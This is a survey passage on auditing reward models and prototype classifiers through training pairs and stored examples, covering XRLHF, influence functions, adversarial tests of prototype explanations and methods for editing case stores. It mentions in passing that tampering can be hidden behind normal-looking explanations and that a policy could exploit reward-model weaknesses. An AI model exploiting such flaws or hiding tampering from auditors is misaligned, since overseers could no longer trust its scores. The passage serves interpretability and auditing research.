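The lists can themselves be biased. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) used attribution methods to pick training pairs for a reward model that would judge answers in science, mathematics and coding. When they kept only a small fraction of 155,577 pairs, influence functions and a related method called TracIn favoured pairs in which people had chosen the longer response. A list with this bias could mislead an auditor looking for a length bias. Driss and colleagues achieved a lower test loss by learning a weight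 for every pair (0.578) than by using the best selection method (0.619); guessing gives 0.693. Like the rankings of Min and colleagues, these weights relate to a whole set of target examples and do not explain individual scores. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) also works at this level. It builds a matrix that links each training pair to aspects of a reward model's behaviour, then uses it to reweight the pairs and retrain the model with less bias.

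Computing time is another obstacle. In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) needed about ten hours on a high-end GPU to calculate the influence of 5,000 pairs on a one-billion-parameter model, without the kind of compression that Min and colleagues used. They studied policies trained directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model, and found that a pair that helped one model could harm another. If the same is true of reward models, an auditor would need a new list of influential pairs each time the developer retrained the model.

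### Tracing a bad response and unlearning its sources

*Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* starts from a single bad response, as an auditor would. Its method, XRLHF, is based on the assumption that a policy produces a response because the reward model scores it highly, and it searches for training pairs that explain the high score. Training is supposed to widen the score gap, θ · dᵢ, on every pair, so a response whose features h lie close to some dᵢ should also score highly.

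The closest pair may still be far away, so XRLHF looks for a group of pairs whose differences average out to the response's features:

h = ω₁d₁ + … + ωₙdₙ, where the weights ω are at least zero and add up to 1

If h is a weighted average of the training differences, the response's score is the same weighted average of the pairs' score gaps, because the last layer is linear. Often h is not such an average, so XRLHF first replaces it with the nearest point that is. It then adds pairs to a set one at a time, starting with those whose differences are closest to this point, until some weighted average of the differences in the set equals the point.

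In one example, a user has a job interview at a relaxed coffee shop and wants to look professional. The policy suggests soft leggings or high-rise jeans with a loose T-shirt. The pairs that XRLHF identifies include one in which someone asked for comfortable, casual trousers and the preferred answer recommended leggings. That preference was reasonable for the question asked, but one could object that it doesn't apply to an interview.

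XRLHF cannot record such a ruling, so it makes the reward model unlearn the pair. It runs training in reverse on all the identified pairs, lowering the probability the reward model gives to the human choices. It then trains the policy to score higher under the altered reward model on the prompts that had bad responses. On the other prompts, a KL penalty keeps the policy close to its earlier behaviour.

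The researchers tested this on dialogue and on summaries of Reddit posts, with 500 validation prompts for each. A separate reward model scored the policy's responses, and the researchers counted those below a threshold as unsatisfactory. They set the threshold by judging 50 responses themselves, and 24% to 29% of responses fell below it. XRLHF traced these to between 836 and 1,073 training pairs, about 2% of the reward model's data. That is roughly seven different pairs per unsatisfactory response, which is few enough for a person to read.

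The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each policy's response to a new test prompt over a response from the model before reinforcement learning. PPO and ReMax are reinforcement learning algorithms.

| Task and policy | PPO | PPO with XRLHF | ReMax | ReMax with XRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, OPT-1.3B | 68.0% | 78.5% | 66.9% | 76.1% |
| Dialogue, Pythia-2.8B | 67.5% | 76.5% | 66.8% | 80.1% |
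| Summaries, Pythia-2.8B | 70.4% | 79.2% | 71.2% | 80.4% |
| Summaries, Llama-2-7B | 68.4% | 72.5% | 67.9% | 78.1% |

The gains range from 4 to 13 percentage points, but they don't show that XRLHF found the right pairs, because the improved policies had an extra round of training aimed at prompts on which another reward model had given them low scores. A fair comparison would give a policy the same extra training after unlearning an equal number of either random pairs or the nearest ones, but the researchers tested neither.

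The researchers also tested removing the KL penalty. Without it, the new policies beat their earlier versions on 83% to 92% of the prompts that had gone badly, but on only 32% to 51% of all validation prompts. With it, they won on 69% to 81% of the bad prompts and 62% to 79% of all validation prompts. The researchers attribute the weaker overall result without the penalty to overfitting to the bad prompts. The altered reward model may also have become worse at judging other responses, since unlearning the trousers pair penalizes advice that was right for the person who asked.

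### Does closeness to training pairs explain a high score?

XRLHF assumes that the reward model gives its training pairs wide score gaps in the right direction. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) checked the data behind the dialogue experiments by training ten reward models on Anthropic's preference pairs and averaging the score gaps for each pair. The average gap was below zero for about a quarter of the pairs, so the models tended to prefer the rejected response even after training on the pair. Three examples they print have gaps of −5.86, 0.0027 and 9.16. There is no reason to expect a response close to the first of these pairs to score highly.

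The assumption fails because one set of weights has to fit all the pairs. Widening the gap on one pair can narrow it on another, as with pairs B and C in the three-pair example, where one person chose the longer response and another chose the shorter. XRLHF could avoid the worst cases by checking each pair's actual score gap before using that pair as an explanation.

Measuring closeness is also a problem, because XRLHF compares the features of one response with the difference between the features of two. Adding the same vector to every response's features leaves every dᵢ and every preference prediction unchanged, but it moves h, so different pairs may now be closest to it. The exact last-layer contributions can also change when they explain a single score, but not when they explain the gap between two responses, because the added vector cancels out. An auditor would therefore do better to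 ask why the reward model scored response A above response B.

Replacing h with the nearest reachable point can lose much of the score. In the three-pair example, h is (0.5, 2), and the nearest average of the three differences is pair B itself. XRLHF would therefore use pair B as the whole explanation, even though pair B's score gap is 0.44 and the response's score is 1.62. Real reward models have thousands of features, so most new responses will probably lie out of reach of the training pairs. The researchers do not report how much of the score this step leaves unexplained.

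XRLHF finds pairs that the reward model treats similarly to the response, which may be useful to an auditor, but it doesn't show that those pairs caused the score. Even a perfect match wouldn't show this, because the weighted average would work just as well with pairs the reward model had never trained on, provided they had suitable features. Influence functions are at least meant to estimate how training pairs affected the score.

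### Recovered cases compared with built-in ones

Recovering training examples lets a developer keep the accuracy of an ordinary reward model and examine one that is already in use. It needs only preference pairs, whereas most exemplar-based scorers need a separate verdict for each response. The best evidence for recovery comes from finding mislabelled pairs in bulk. A developer could use influence functions this way to clean a dataset before turning it into a case store.

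Built-in exemplars are better for a dispute over one score. A nearest-neighbour scorer with k set to 5 uses five cases, and the auditor can identify them and how much each counted without estimating anything. With an ordinary reward model, the auditor has to choose between the lists that different methods produce. If an objection to a recovered pair succeeds, the only remedies are retraining and unlearning. If a case is ruled not to apply, an ordinary reward model has no way to leave it out when calculating that score.

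*Wrapper Boxes* (2023) combines the two approaches for text classification. It keeps a trained network's encoder and replaces the final linear layer with a simple, interpretable classifier, so the training examples it shows are the ones it used to make the prediction. A developer could convert a reward model the same way, for example by running a nearest-neighbour scorer on its features.

Such a scorer would still depend on an encoder trained on thousands of preference pairs, and its list of neighbours would not show which of those pairs led the encoder to treat two responses as similar. Influence functions can in principle trace that similarity back to specific pairs, because they cover the encoder's weights as well as the last layer's.

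## Whether the displayed example explains the score

A list of cases can mislead a reader even when it accounts for the whole score, because the encoder may have matched the cases on features the reader doesn't notice.

Nearly all the evidence on this problem comes from experiments on image classifiers with prototype layers, most of them trained to identify birds. Researchers do not seem to have run any of these experiments on a reward model.

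### Similar to the network and similar to a person

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that ProtoPNet's explanations make sense only if two image patches are close in the network's embedding space exactly when they look similar to a person. Otherwise, a person can understand a match only by examining the embeddings, which nobody can interpret. The researchers tested both directions of this condition on networks trained on the standard dataset of photographs of 200 bird species.

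For the first half, they looked for patches that the network would match but a person would not. They took a photograph that the network classified correctly and chose a prototype that it had matched sensibly, such as a head prototype matched to the bird's head. Then they searched for a slight change to the pixels that would lower the similarity at the head and raise it somewhere else. No colour value could change by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is too little for a person to notice. In their examples, the network then matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity than before, and still named the right species.

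They also measured how often this works by trying to move the five best-matching prototypes for each of 200 photographs. They counted a photograph as a success if at least one prototype moved, which is a generous standard. They succeeded on 99.5% of photographs with one encoder and 93.0% with another.

Their second experiment used a flaw that could arise by accident if a dataset came from two sources. JPEG compression leaves marks in a picture that people barely see. The researchers heavily compressed the photographs of 100 species and left those of the other 100 unchanged. Networks trained on this mixture identified 80% to 82% of test birds when the test photographs had the same treatment, but only 45% to 50% when they were the uncompressed originals. On the originals, similarities to the best-matching prototypes also dropped sharply, and other prototypes often became the best matches.

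The networks had evidently learned to use the compression marks, which narrow the possible species from 200 to 100. An auditor reading the explanations would have seen bird heads matched to bird heads and had no reason to suspect this.

The compression experiment may be the more relevant of the two for reward models, because something similar has already happened with them. Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models inferred from style which language model had written a response, and favoured some language models over others. If most of the approved answers in a case store came from one language model and most of the rejected ones from another, a scorer could match new answers to stored ones by authorship, while the auditor saw pairs of sensible answers on the same topic.

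### A bird classifier with car prototypes

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, tested whether a classifier needs prototypes that make sense. They trained ProtoViT, the vision transformer with flexible prototypes, to identify birds. Then they replaced each prototype with the most similar patch they could find in a collection of car photographs and fine-tuned the model. They also tried patches from bird species that were not in the dataset. The table shows the accuracy on birds with three encoders:

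| Encoder | Original bird prototypes | Prototypes from other bird species | Prototypes from cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |

With the best encoder, the model lost only 1.5 percentage points, but its explanations became absurd. When a model with car prototypes identified a least auklet, a small seabird, the most important feature was the resemblance between the bird's eye and a headlight, which scored 3.23 out of 4. Other prototypes matched black wings to black car doors.

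Some simple algebra suggests why this can work. Suppose embeddings have two dimensions and a length of 1, and an ordinary reward model scores a response with embedding h as (1, 0.5) · h. A developer now stores two irrelevant texts, a weather report with embedding (0.6, 0.8) and a recipe with embedding (0.8, −0.6), and gives them weights of 1.0 and 0.5. For every response,

1.0 × (similarity to the weather report) + 0.5 × (similarity to the recipe) = (1, 0.5) · h

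The new scorer gives exactly the same scores as the old one. It also displays two readable texts whose shares add up to the score, although neither text is related to the quality of the response. With a thousand dimensions, the developer would need a thousand texts, and almost any thousand would work. ProtoViT's matching is more complicated than this, but it has about 2,000 prototypes and adjustable weights, so the same effect may explain part of the result.

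The experiment shows that high accuracy is no evidence that the displayed examples mean anything, but it does not show that ordinary bird prototypes are arbitrary. Baniecki and Biecek chose car patches that were close to the original prototypes, so training on birds had already determined where the replacements should lie. The smallest model also lost almost seven points of accuracy.

A nearest-neighbour scorer is much less prone to this problem. It averages verdicts that came from people and has no weights to refit, so it could not produce sensible scores from a store full of weather reports. A prototype reward model can get some of the same protection by using few stored responses and requiring each weight to have the same sign as the reviewers' verdict.

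Baniecki and Biecek also found that someone who tampers with a prototype classifier can hide the tampering behind normal-looking explanations.

### Where the match appears in the picture

The rectangle that ProtoPNet draws around a match is only approximate. The software enlarges the 7-by-7 grid of similarities to the size of the picture and marks the area with the highest similarity, but each cell also depends on pixels outside the area it covers.

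In *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) checked these highlights by deleting pixels. If the highlighted pixels produced the match, deleting them should destroy it, but in one example this had little or no effect. They also tried methods that trace the similarity back through the encoder to the pixels that influenced it. When they deleted the 1% of pixels that one such method ranked highest, the similarity fell to 2% of its original value.

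The faulty highlights made the models look biased. ProtoTree is a related bird classifier that arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. Its original highlights showed background, such as branches, and hardly any of the bird for 35.4% of its prototypes. With the most faithful tracing method, the figure was 0.5%, or one prototype. An auditor who trusted the original highlights might have discarded about a third of the prototypes because of a highlighting error. Xu-Darme and colleagues also cite earlier work in which imprecise highlights hid a real bias.

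In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) changed only the pixels outside the highlighted rectangle, choosing the changes that would weaken the match most. If the match depended only on pixels inside the rectangle, these changes would have no effect. The table shows the results for four classifiers. The shift is the percentage of the combined area of the old and new rectangles that lies in only one of them.

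| Classifier | Shift of the rectangle | Fall in similarity | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% | 23.7% | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| ProtoTree | 27.7% | 6.5% | 82.5% | 70.4% |
| ProtoPool | 31.8% | 11.2% | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| TesNet | 16.0% | 3.4% | 81.6% | 75.8% |

These are worst cases, and ordinary changes of background would do less damage. Sacha and colleagues also reduced the problem with fairly little extra computation. They covered random rectangles in the training pictures and penalized the network if a prototype's similarities changed when they hid everything outside its highlighted area. For ProtoPNet, the shift fell to 8.5% and the loss of similarity to 1.7%, while accuracy on unaltered pictures stayed at 76.5%. The penalty made training take about 40% longer.

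Newer classifiers try to prevent the leak instead of penalizing it. *ProtoMask* (2025) cuts a picture into segments before encoding it, which limits what each prototype can depend on. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) describes a stricter check, in which the encoder receives only the highlighted regions. All the part- and prototype-based vision transformers in the study failed this check, losing most of their accuracy. The study's own classifier is designed to pass it. That classifier's explanations predicted the effect of removing a part of the picture with a rank correlation of 0.94. The field has not settled on a standard measure. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* offers 22 measures, 13 of them new.

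A reward model that uses whole responses as exemplars avoids this problem because it doesn't have to locate a matching part. Xu-Darme and colleagues excluded classifiers with whole-picture prototypes from their study for the same reason. The problem returns if a scorer highlights the sentence that matched. A language model's hidden state for "this is safe to take" also depends on the text before it, so the match might come from a drug named three paragraphs earlier. An auditor could check this by embedding the sentence alone and seeing whether it still matches.

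### Whether examples help people catch errors

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, tested explanations on people who were not bird experts. They ran 19 studies with 50 online participants each, or 950 in total. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree explain their predictions with prototypes, while the two other methods in the studies, GradCAM and BagNet, use heatmaps of the regions that mattered. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation, but no species names, and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw four possible predictions with an explanation for each and had to pick the correct one, so guessing would get 25%. These are the results for bird photographs, with the last column covering only those that the model had classified correctly:

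| Method | Believed correct predictions | Believed wrong predictions | Picked the correct one of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |

Participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. ProtoPNet's explanations helped them somewhat in telling right predictions from wrong ones, but ProtoTree's hardly helped. Participants also rated how similar the matched patches looked. Their ratings had almost no correlation with ProtoTree's similarity scores (0.06), and Kim and colleagues found no significant relationship for ProtoPNet either. This is direct evidence that the condition Hoffmann and colleagues set was not met on unaltered photographs.

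Participants still liked having explanations. On average, they wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate before they would switch to it for low-risk uses, and 10.9 points for high-risk ones.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes these studies for asking people to give fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, which it argues they do unreliably. It also notes that participants did not see the model's similarity values, which determine how much each prototype counts. An auditor with the full list of weights might do better. But the full explanation of one ProtoPNet prediction includes ten prototypes with their source pictures, heatmaps, scores and weights, and Kim and colleagues simplified it after pilot studies.

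Nearest-neighbour examples can also make people too trusting. In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022), users accepted up to 81.5% of a bird classifier's wrong predictions after seeing examples from the predicted species. In *PCNN* (2023), Nguyen, Chen and colleagues suspected that the choice of examples caused this. If a classifier mistakes one kind of tern for another, the closest pictures of the wrong tern will look convincing, and the user may not know that a similar species exists.

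The test had 60 participants, none of them bird experts. Each participant saw 30 photographs and decided whether to accept the classifier's answer for each one. Alongside each photograph, 33 participants saw five examples from the predicted species, while the other 27 saw one example from each of the five most probable species.

| Examples shown | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers accepted | Overall accuracy |
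|---|---|---|---|
| Five from the predicted species | 22.3% | 91.0% | 54.6% |
| One from each of five species | 49.3% | 79.8% | 64.6% |

Examples from rival species more than doubled the errors that people caught, but also made them doubt more correct answers. Whether showing rival examples is better depends on how often the classifier is wrong. The researchers sampled equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, but the classifier was right 88.6% of the time. If people behaved the same way at that rate, those who saw only the predicted species would decide correctly about 83% of the time, compared with 76% for those who saw rival species. An auditor may still prefer the rival examples, because missing a bad score could be worse than rechecking a good one.

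A reward model could show the closest approved response and the closest rejected one, whatever the score. A nearest-neighbour scorer often does this already, because its neighbours can have conflicting verdicts. Showing only the cases that contributed most to the score could easily be one-sided.

Examples may also change people's own judgements. Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't you see my neighbor?*, asked people to predict whether an image classifier would label a picture correctly. Participants did better when they could see the picture's nearest neighbours, as measured by the classifier's network. But the neighbours also appeared to change how participants themselves classified the picture. Similarly, an auditor who has just read five rejected answers may find fault with a sixth that they would otherwise have approved.

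More faithful explanations might help. In a pilot study with 33 people, *Keeping Parts Honest* found that participants correctly predicted the classifier's decision more often with its explanations than with those of three rival methods. The sample was small, and the paper cites an estimate that fewer than 1% of papers on explainable AI test their explanations on people.

### Possible remedies

Hoffmann and colleagues tried to repair both faults they had found. They used adversarial training against the tiny changes that moved a prototype, which meant training on pictures with added noise designed to cause mistakes. The success rate of their attack fell from 99.5% to 34.0% with one encoder and from 93.0% to 27.0% with the other. Accuracy on normal pictures also fell, from 75.8% to 56.3% with the first encoder and from 79.6% to 58.8% with the second. Few developers would accept a loss of about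 20 points for better explanations. Baniecki and Biecek cite a 2024 study by Sourati and colleagues that found adversarial training also made prototype-based text classifiers more robust.

The compression problem was much easier to fix. The researchers compressed training pictures at random, so that compression marks no longer indicated the species. The new networks classified 76% to 78% of uncompressed pictures correctly, and 75% to 77% of the half-compressed set. Their similarities also became much steadier, though not perfectly steady. A reward model's developer could similarly rewrite training responses in random styles so that style no longer predicts the verdict, but this works only for shortcuts the developer has thought of.

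Another option is to train the similarity measure on hard cases. Nguyen and colleagues took a bird classifier's ten most probable species for each photograph and found the closest training picture of each. Choosing the species whose picture had the highest cosine similarity to the photograph was correct only 60.2% of the time. They trained a second network, a comparator, to judge whether two pictures show the same species, using pairs from species that the classifier found hard to tell apart. Choosing by the comparator's score raised accuracy to 87.7%. For text, the hard pairs would be answers that read alike but differ in a fact that matters. The comparator would be opaque, but a person could check its judgment of any pair.

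Baniecki and Biecek recommend replacing prototypes with named concepts. In a concept bottleneck model, people label the training examples with concepts such as "black wings", the network learns to detect these concepts, and a final layer uses only the detected concepts. Replacing "black wings" with a car door would make the label plainly false. Laguna and colleagues' concept-based reward model has the same advantage. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of research on part prototypes, suggests combining the two approaches, so that each prototype keeps its example and also has a label for what it represents. A stored answer might then appear with the label "recommends an unsafe dose".

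A label doesn't guarantee that the network uses the concept it names. Kim and colleagues cite a study that found that learned concepts did not correspond to the real-world ones. *This looks like what?* warns that if a separate vision-language model writes the description, it describes what that model detects in the prototype, which may be unrelated to why the classifier found a match.

A visible mismatch can still be useful to an auditor. If a model displays a headlight as its reason for identifying an auklet, the auditor can see that something is wrong with the model, whereas an ordinary classifier would give the same answer with no sign of trouble. Similarly, if a reward model matches a question about insulin to a stored answer about houseplants, the auditor knows to distrust the score. This is a good but limited argument for showing exemplars. They don't expose shortcuts that produce plausible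 matches, such as the compression marks, and the ProtoTree highlights show that an apparent mismatch can be a fault of the display. Auditors also have to notice the mismatch, and the participants in HIVE often did not.

### Answers that read alike

Plausible but misleading matches are more likely with text than with images. Photographs of different birds usually have a visible difference that a person can point to, but two medical answers can share their topic, tone, length and nearly every word, and differ only in whether the patient should take one tablet or two.

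The condition that Hoffmann and colleagues set therefore needs to be narrower for a reward model. Two answers can resemble each other in many ways, but a scorer should treat them as similar only when they share what the verdict was based on. If reviewers rejected an answer because it recommended an unsafe dose, the case should count against other answers that recommend unsafe doses, however they are worded, and not against safe answers in the same style.

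Suppose the store contains an answer that tells a patient to take two tablets after missing one, in a friendly tone and with bullet points. Reviewers rejected it. In this made-up example, the encoder gives three new answers the following similarities to it:

| New answer | Advice | Style | Similarity to the stored answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Take two tablets | Friendly, with bullet points | 0.95 |
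| B | Take two tablets | One blunt sentence | 0.60 |
| C | Take one tablet | Friendly, with bullet points | 0.93 |

The three rows show that the match depends almost entirely on style. Changing the style lowers the similarity by 0.35, while reversing the advice lowers it by 0.02. The stored case would therefore count heavily against the safe answer C and much less against the dangerous answer B. An auditor has to compare more than one pair of texts to see this. One who checked only answer A would find the explanation excellent, because the stored answer gives the same dangerous advice.

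Real encoders may do better or worse than this one, but Liu and colleagues found that ordinary reward models are sensitive to formatting and tone, which is a reason to worry. A policy trained on the scores could also learn to exploit such a weakness.

### Tests for a reward-model auditor

The table suggests a test that needs no access to the encoder's internals. For each of a few hundred responses, the auditor prepares one version that changes the style but keeps the content, and another that changes a decisive fact but keeps the style. The style edit should barely change the list of cases and the score, while the factual edit should change both. Image researchers do the same when they alter a picture's colour, shape or texture to see which a prototype responds to, and *This looks like what?* recommends such edits because they are faithful to the model. A language model could write most of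 the versions, but people would need to check a sample, because a rewrite in a blunter style can easily drop a warning that mattered.

Another test is to remove a displayed case and recalculate the score. In the medicine example from the first section, three cases with similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 and verdicts of 1, 0 and 0 gave a score of 0.45. If the first case is removed and the next closest has a similarity of 0.45 and a verdict of 1, the score becomes 0.45/1.55, or 0.29. For a nearest-neighbour scorer, anyone can calculate the new score in advance, so the test mainly confirms that nothing else affects it. The test is more informative when the cases are examples in a language model's prompt, because nobody can predict the result. In both designs, the auditor should remove any near-copies along with the case, since one of them may otherwise take its place.

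The auditor should also replace the displayed cases with random ones. ALEC kept about half of its gain on helpfulness when it used the farthest entries in its memory instead of the nearest. Removing one entry at a time might not have revealed this. For a prototype reward model, the developer can go further and repeat the car experiment by replacing every stored response with irrelevant text and refitting the weights. If the accuracy hardly changes, the original accuracy was not evidence that the stored responses explain the scores.

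Scorers that are supposed to flag unfamiliar responses need to be tested separately on text unlike anything in the store. In the original tests of PIP-Net, a model trained on pets rejected most pictures of other things. But when Baniecki and Biecek trained PIP-Net on medical images, it treated about 65% of bird photographs as familiar.

If the display shows only the most important cases, the auditor needs to know whether the hidden ones could change the conclusion. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) describes ways to find explanations that guarantee an image classifier's prediction. For a reward model that adds up weighted similarities, a simple version of this check takes only arithmetic. Suppose the displayed cases contribute −1.35, and all similarities lie between 0 and 1. If the positive weights of the hidden cases add up to 0.8 and their negative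 weights to −0.6, the score must lie between −1.95 and −0.55, so the displayed cases guarantee a negative score. If the hidden positive weights added up to 2.0, the score could be as high as 0.65, and the displayed cases would no longer guarantee that it is negative.

None of these tests measures whether the cases help a person. To measure that, the auditor would give reviewers a set of scores, some known to be wrong, and ask which to reject. Some reviewers should see no cases. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Nguyen and colleagues included such a group, so their results cannot show whether examples were better than no examples. The other reviewers should first see the cases without their verdicts, because a reviewer who sees five cases marked "rejected" can guess the score without reading them, as the workers in Xie and colleagues' study could. The auditor should report the share of wrong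 scores rejected and the share of correct scores rejected separately, so that the developer can work out how reviewers would perform at the scorer's actual error rate.

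## Editing and contesting a score through its cases

An auditor may confirm that the displayed cases produced a score and still think the score is wrong. The remedy is to edit the case store or to argue that one of the cases does not apply. Editing a nearest-neighbour scorer takes only arithmetic, but editing a prototype network is harder. The evidence on editing prototype networks comes from image classifiers. The best-developed methods for arguing about cases come from law.

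### Four edits to a case store

In the earlier example, three cases gave an output a score of 0.74. Case A had a verdict of +2.0 and a similarity of 0.9, case B had +1.0 and 0.8, and case C had −1.5 and 0.6. Suppose the next closest case, D, has a verdict of −0.5 and a similarity of 0.5. It doesn't count towards the score, because k is 3. An auditor can delete a case, relabel it, add a new one or change a case's weight:

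| Edit | Cases used | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A, B, C | 1.7 / 2.3 | 0.74 |
| Delete A | B, C, D | (0.8 − 0.9 − 0.25) / 1.9 | −0.18 |
| Relabel C from −1.5 to +0.5 | A, B, C | (1.8 + 0.8 + 0.3) / 2.3 | 1.26 |
| Add E, with verdict −1.0 and similarity 0.65 | A, B, E | (1.8 + 0.8 − 0.65) / 2.35 | 0.83 |
| Halve the weight of A | A, B, C | (0.9 + 0.8 − 0.9) / 1.85 | 0.43 |

Deleting A removes a favourable verdict and also brings D into the calculation. Without D, the score would still have fallen to −0.07, so most of the fall comes from losing A.

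Relabelling is the easiest edit to predict because it neither adds nor removes a case. The score changes by the change in the verdict times the case's share of the total similarity. Here, the score changes by 2.0 × 0.6/2.3, or 0.52.

Adding an unfavourable case can raise a score. Case E does so because it replaces C, which was worse. With k set to 4, adding E would have lowered the score from 0.52 to 0.36. An auditor who adds an unfavourable case should therefore recalculate the scores it was meant to lower.

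Reweighting suits a verdict that is probably right but less reliable than the others, perhaps because only one reviewer gave it.

Deleting, relabelling or reweighting a case changes only the scores of outputs that have it among their three nearest cases, because no other score is calculated from it. Adding a case affects only outputs that are closer to it than to their current third neighbour. If the developer keeps a log of each output's neighbours, then before making an edit the auditor can list every past score it would change, though this isn't possible with an ordinary reward model.

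Deleting A can move the scores on the list in different directions. If another output's next closest case has a verdict of +3.0, that output's score might rise. If the encoder matches answers mainly by style, the list will also include outputs the auditor did not mean to change.

### Why prototypes are harder to edit

A prototype reward model compares every output with every prototype, so deleting a prototype can change every score. For a given output, the score changes by the prototype's weight times its similarity to that output. Training also fits the encoder and the last layer to the existing prototypes, so they may work badly with a different set.

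*Improving Prototypical Visual Explanations with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining* (Li, Netzorg and colleagues, 2024) measured the damage on ProtoPNet bird classifiers. The researchers wanted to replace prototypes that people found poor, such as those that matched the background. Six online workers rated each of 700 pictures, shown with the matching area highlighted, from 1 to 5, mainly by how much of the highlight fell on the bird. From 500 of the average ratings, the researchers built 49,000 comparisons and trained a reward model on them with the Bradley-Terry loss. This model is an ordinary opaque network that scores a classifier's explanations rather than a policy's outputs. It ranked new pairs correctly 90% of the time.

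The R3 method uses these scores to move mediocre prototypes towards better-rated parts of the training pictures. It replaces the worst prototypes with randomly chosen patches that score above a threshold and come from the same species. Finally, it retrains the whole network with ProtoPNet's original loss.

With one encoder, accuracy fell from 77.6% to 50.4% when the prototypes changed, and retraining raised it to 79.6%. Across six versions of the classifier, changing the prototypes lowered accuracy by 14 to 27 percentage points, but after retraining, five of the six were slightly more accurate than they had been at the start. The prototypes' average score from the reward model rose from 0.47 to 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, but this is weak evidence that they improved, because the same reward model had chosen the edits. On a separate measure, the share of each prototype's response that fell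 on the bird rose from 73.2% to 86.8%.

Retraining repaired the accuracy but also changed the encoder, so any of the network's similarity scores may have changed. An auditor who had approved the other prototypes would need to check them again.

The network may also relearn the fault that the auditor removed. *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with a tool, ProtoPDebug. A user looks at the pictures that each prototype matches most strongly and marks any match that relies on something irrelevant. The tool cuts out that part of the picture and adds its embedding to a forbidden list. Retraining then penalizes the strongest similarity between each class's prototypes and anything on the list. Users can also mark good matches, and a similar term rewards the network for keeping them.

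In a controlled test with five bird species, the researchers put coloured squares on the training pictures of three species and left the test pictures clean. After a user marked one example of each square, ProtoPDebug did as well as a network trained without the squares. A rival method did worse, even with a map of the relevant pixels for every training picture.

The researchers also tried two harder problems, measuring accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier. On five bird species that the network tended to recognize by their backgrounds, the average F1 score rose from 0.56 to 0.62, and the share of the prototypes' response that fell on the bird rose from 0.68 to 0.88. On chest X-rays, where earlier classifiers had detected COVID-19 from marks left by the imaging process, F1 rose from 0.26 to 0.54.

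The bird classifier needed two rounds of feedback before the user accepted every prototype. After the user forbade the tree branches behind one species, the retrained network matched a chain instead. A reward model might similarly replace a preference for bullet points with a preference for bold headings, so an auditor should inspect it again after each correction.

Bontempelli and colleagues also mention iProto-TREX, a text classifier that lets users remove or swap prototypes made from snippets of text. It has no penalty for relearning prototypes that users have removed.

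### Choosing among equally accurate networks

Retraining is slow, and it may be unnecessary if another set of weights already fits the data about as well. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) introduces Proto-RSet, a method for finding such alternatives. A Rashomon set contains all models whose loss is below a chosen limit. Finding every such network would be impractical, so Proto-RSet freezes the encoder and the prototypes and varies only the weights in the last layer.

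Near the best weights, the loss rises approximately as a quadratic function of the changes to them. Take a made-up network with two prototypes that often match the same pictures, each with a best weight of 1. If d₁ and d₂ are the changes to the two weights, the rise in the loss might be

rise = ½ × (d₁² + 1.6·d₁·d₂ + d₂²)

Deleting the first prototype means setting its weight to 0, so d₁ is −1. If the second weight stays at 1, the loss rises by 0.50. Raising the second weight to 1.8, the best choice, reduces that increase to 0.18. If the limit on the increase is 0.2, the auditor can delete the prototype as long as the other weight adjusts. If the limit is 0.1, no choice of weights meets it, and the software reports that the prototype cannot be removed. In a real bird classifier, deleting one prototype roughly doubled the weight of another, although the two prototypes looked fairly different.

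To test the method on people, Donnelly and colleagues added coloured squares to the training pictures of 100 bird species and asked 31 online participants to remove every prototype that had latched on to a square. The participants removed 80.8 prototypes on average. The researchers then applied the same removals with other methods:

| Method | Computing time | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
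| Delete and leave the other weights alone | almost none | −6.4 |
| Delete and retrain the last layer | 8.4 minutes | −0.6 |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 minutes | +0.8 |
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 minutes | −0.5 |

ProtoPDebug's results varied widely around their average, with a standard deviation of 10.4 points, compared with 0.7 for Proto-RSet. Retraining the last layer preserved accuracy nearly as well, but it only penalized the weights of the deleted prototypes, so some of those prototypes still affected predictions.

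The researchers also edited a skin lesion classifier with 21 prototypes, ten of which they judged to miss the lesion or duplicate another prototype. Removing nine of the ten raised accuracy from 70.4% to 71.0%. Proto-RSet marked the tenth as not removable, and when the researchers removed all ten anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%.

Such a warning means that the network can't fit the data without the prototype, not that the prototype is legitimate. If people in a preference dataset tended to choose long answers, a reward model might be unable to match their choices without a prototype that rewards length. The developer would then have to decide whether to fit the data or follow the auditor. Even if a deletion succeeds, the prototype that gains weight as a result may have the same fault.

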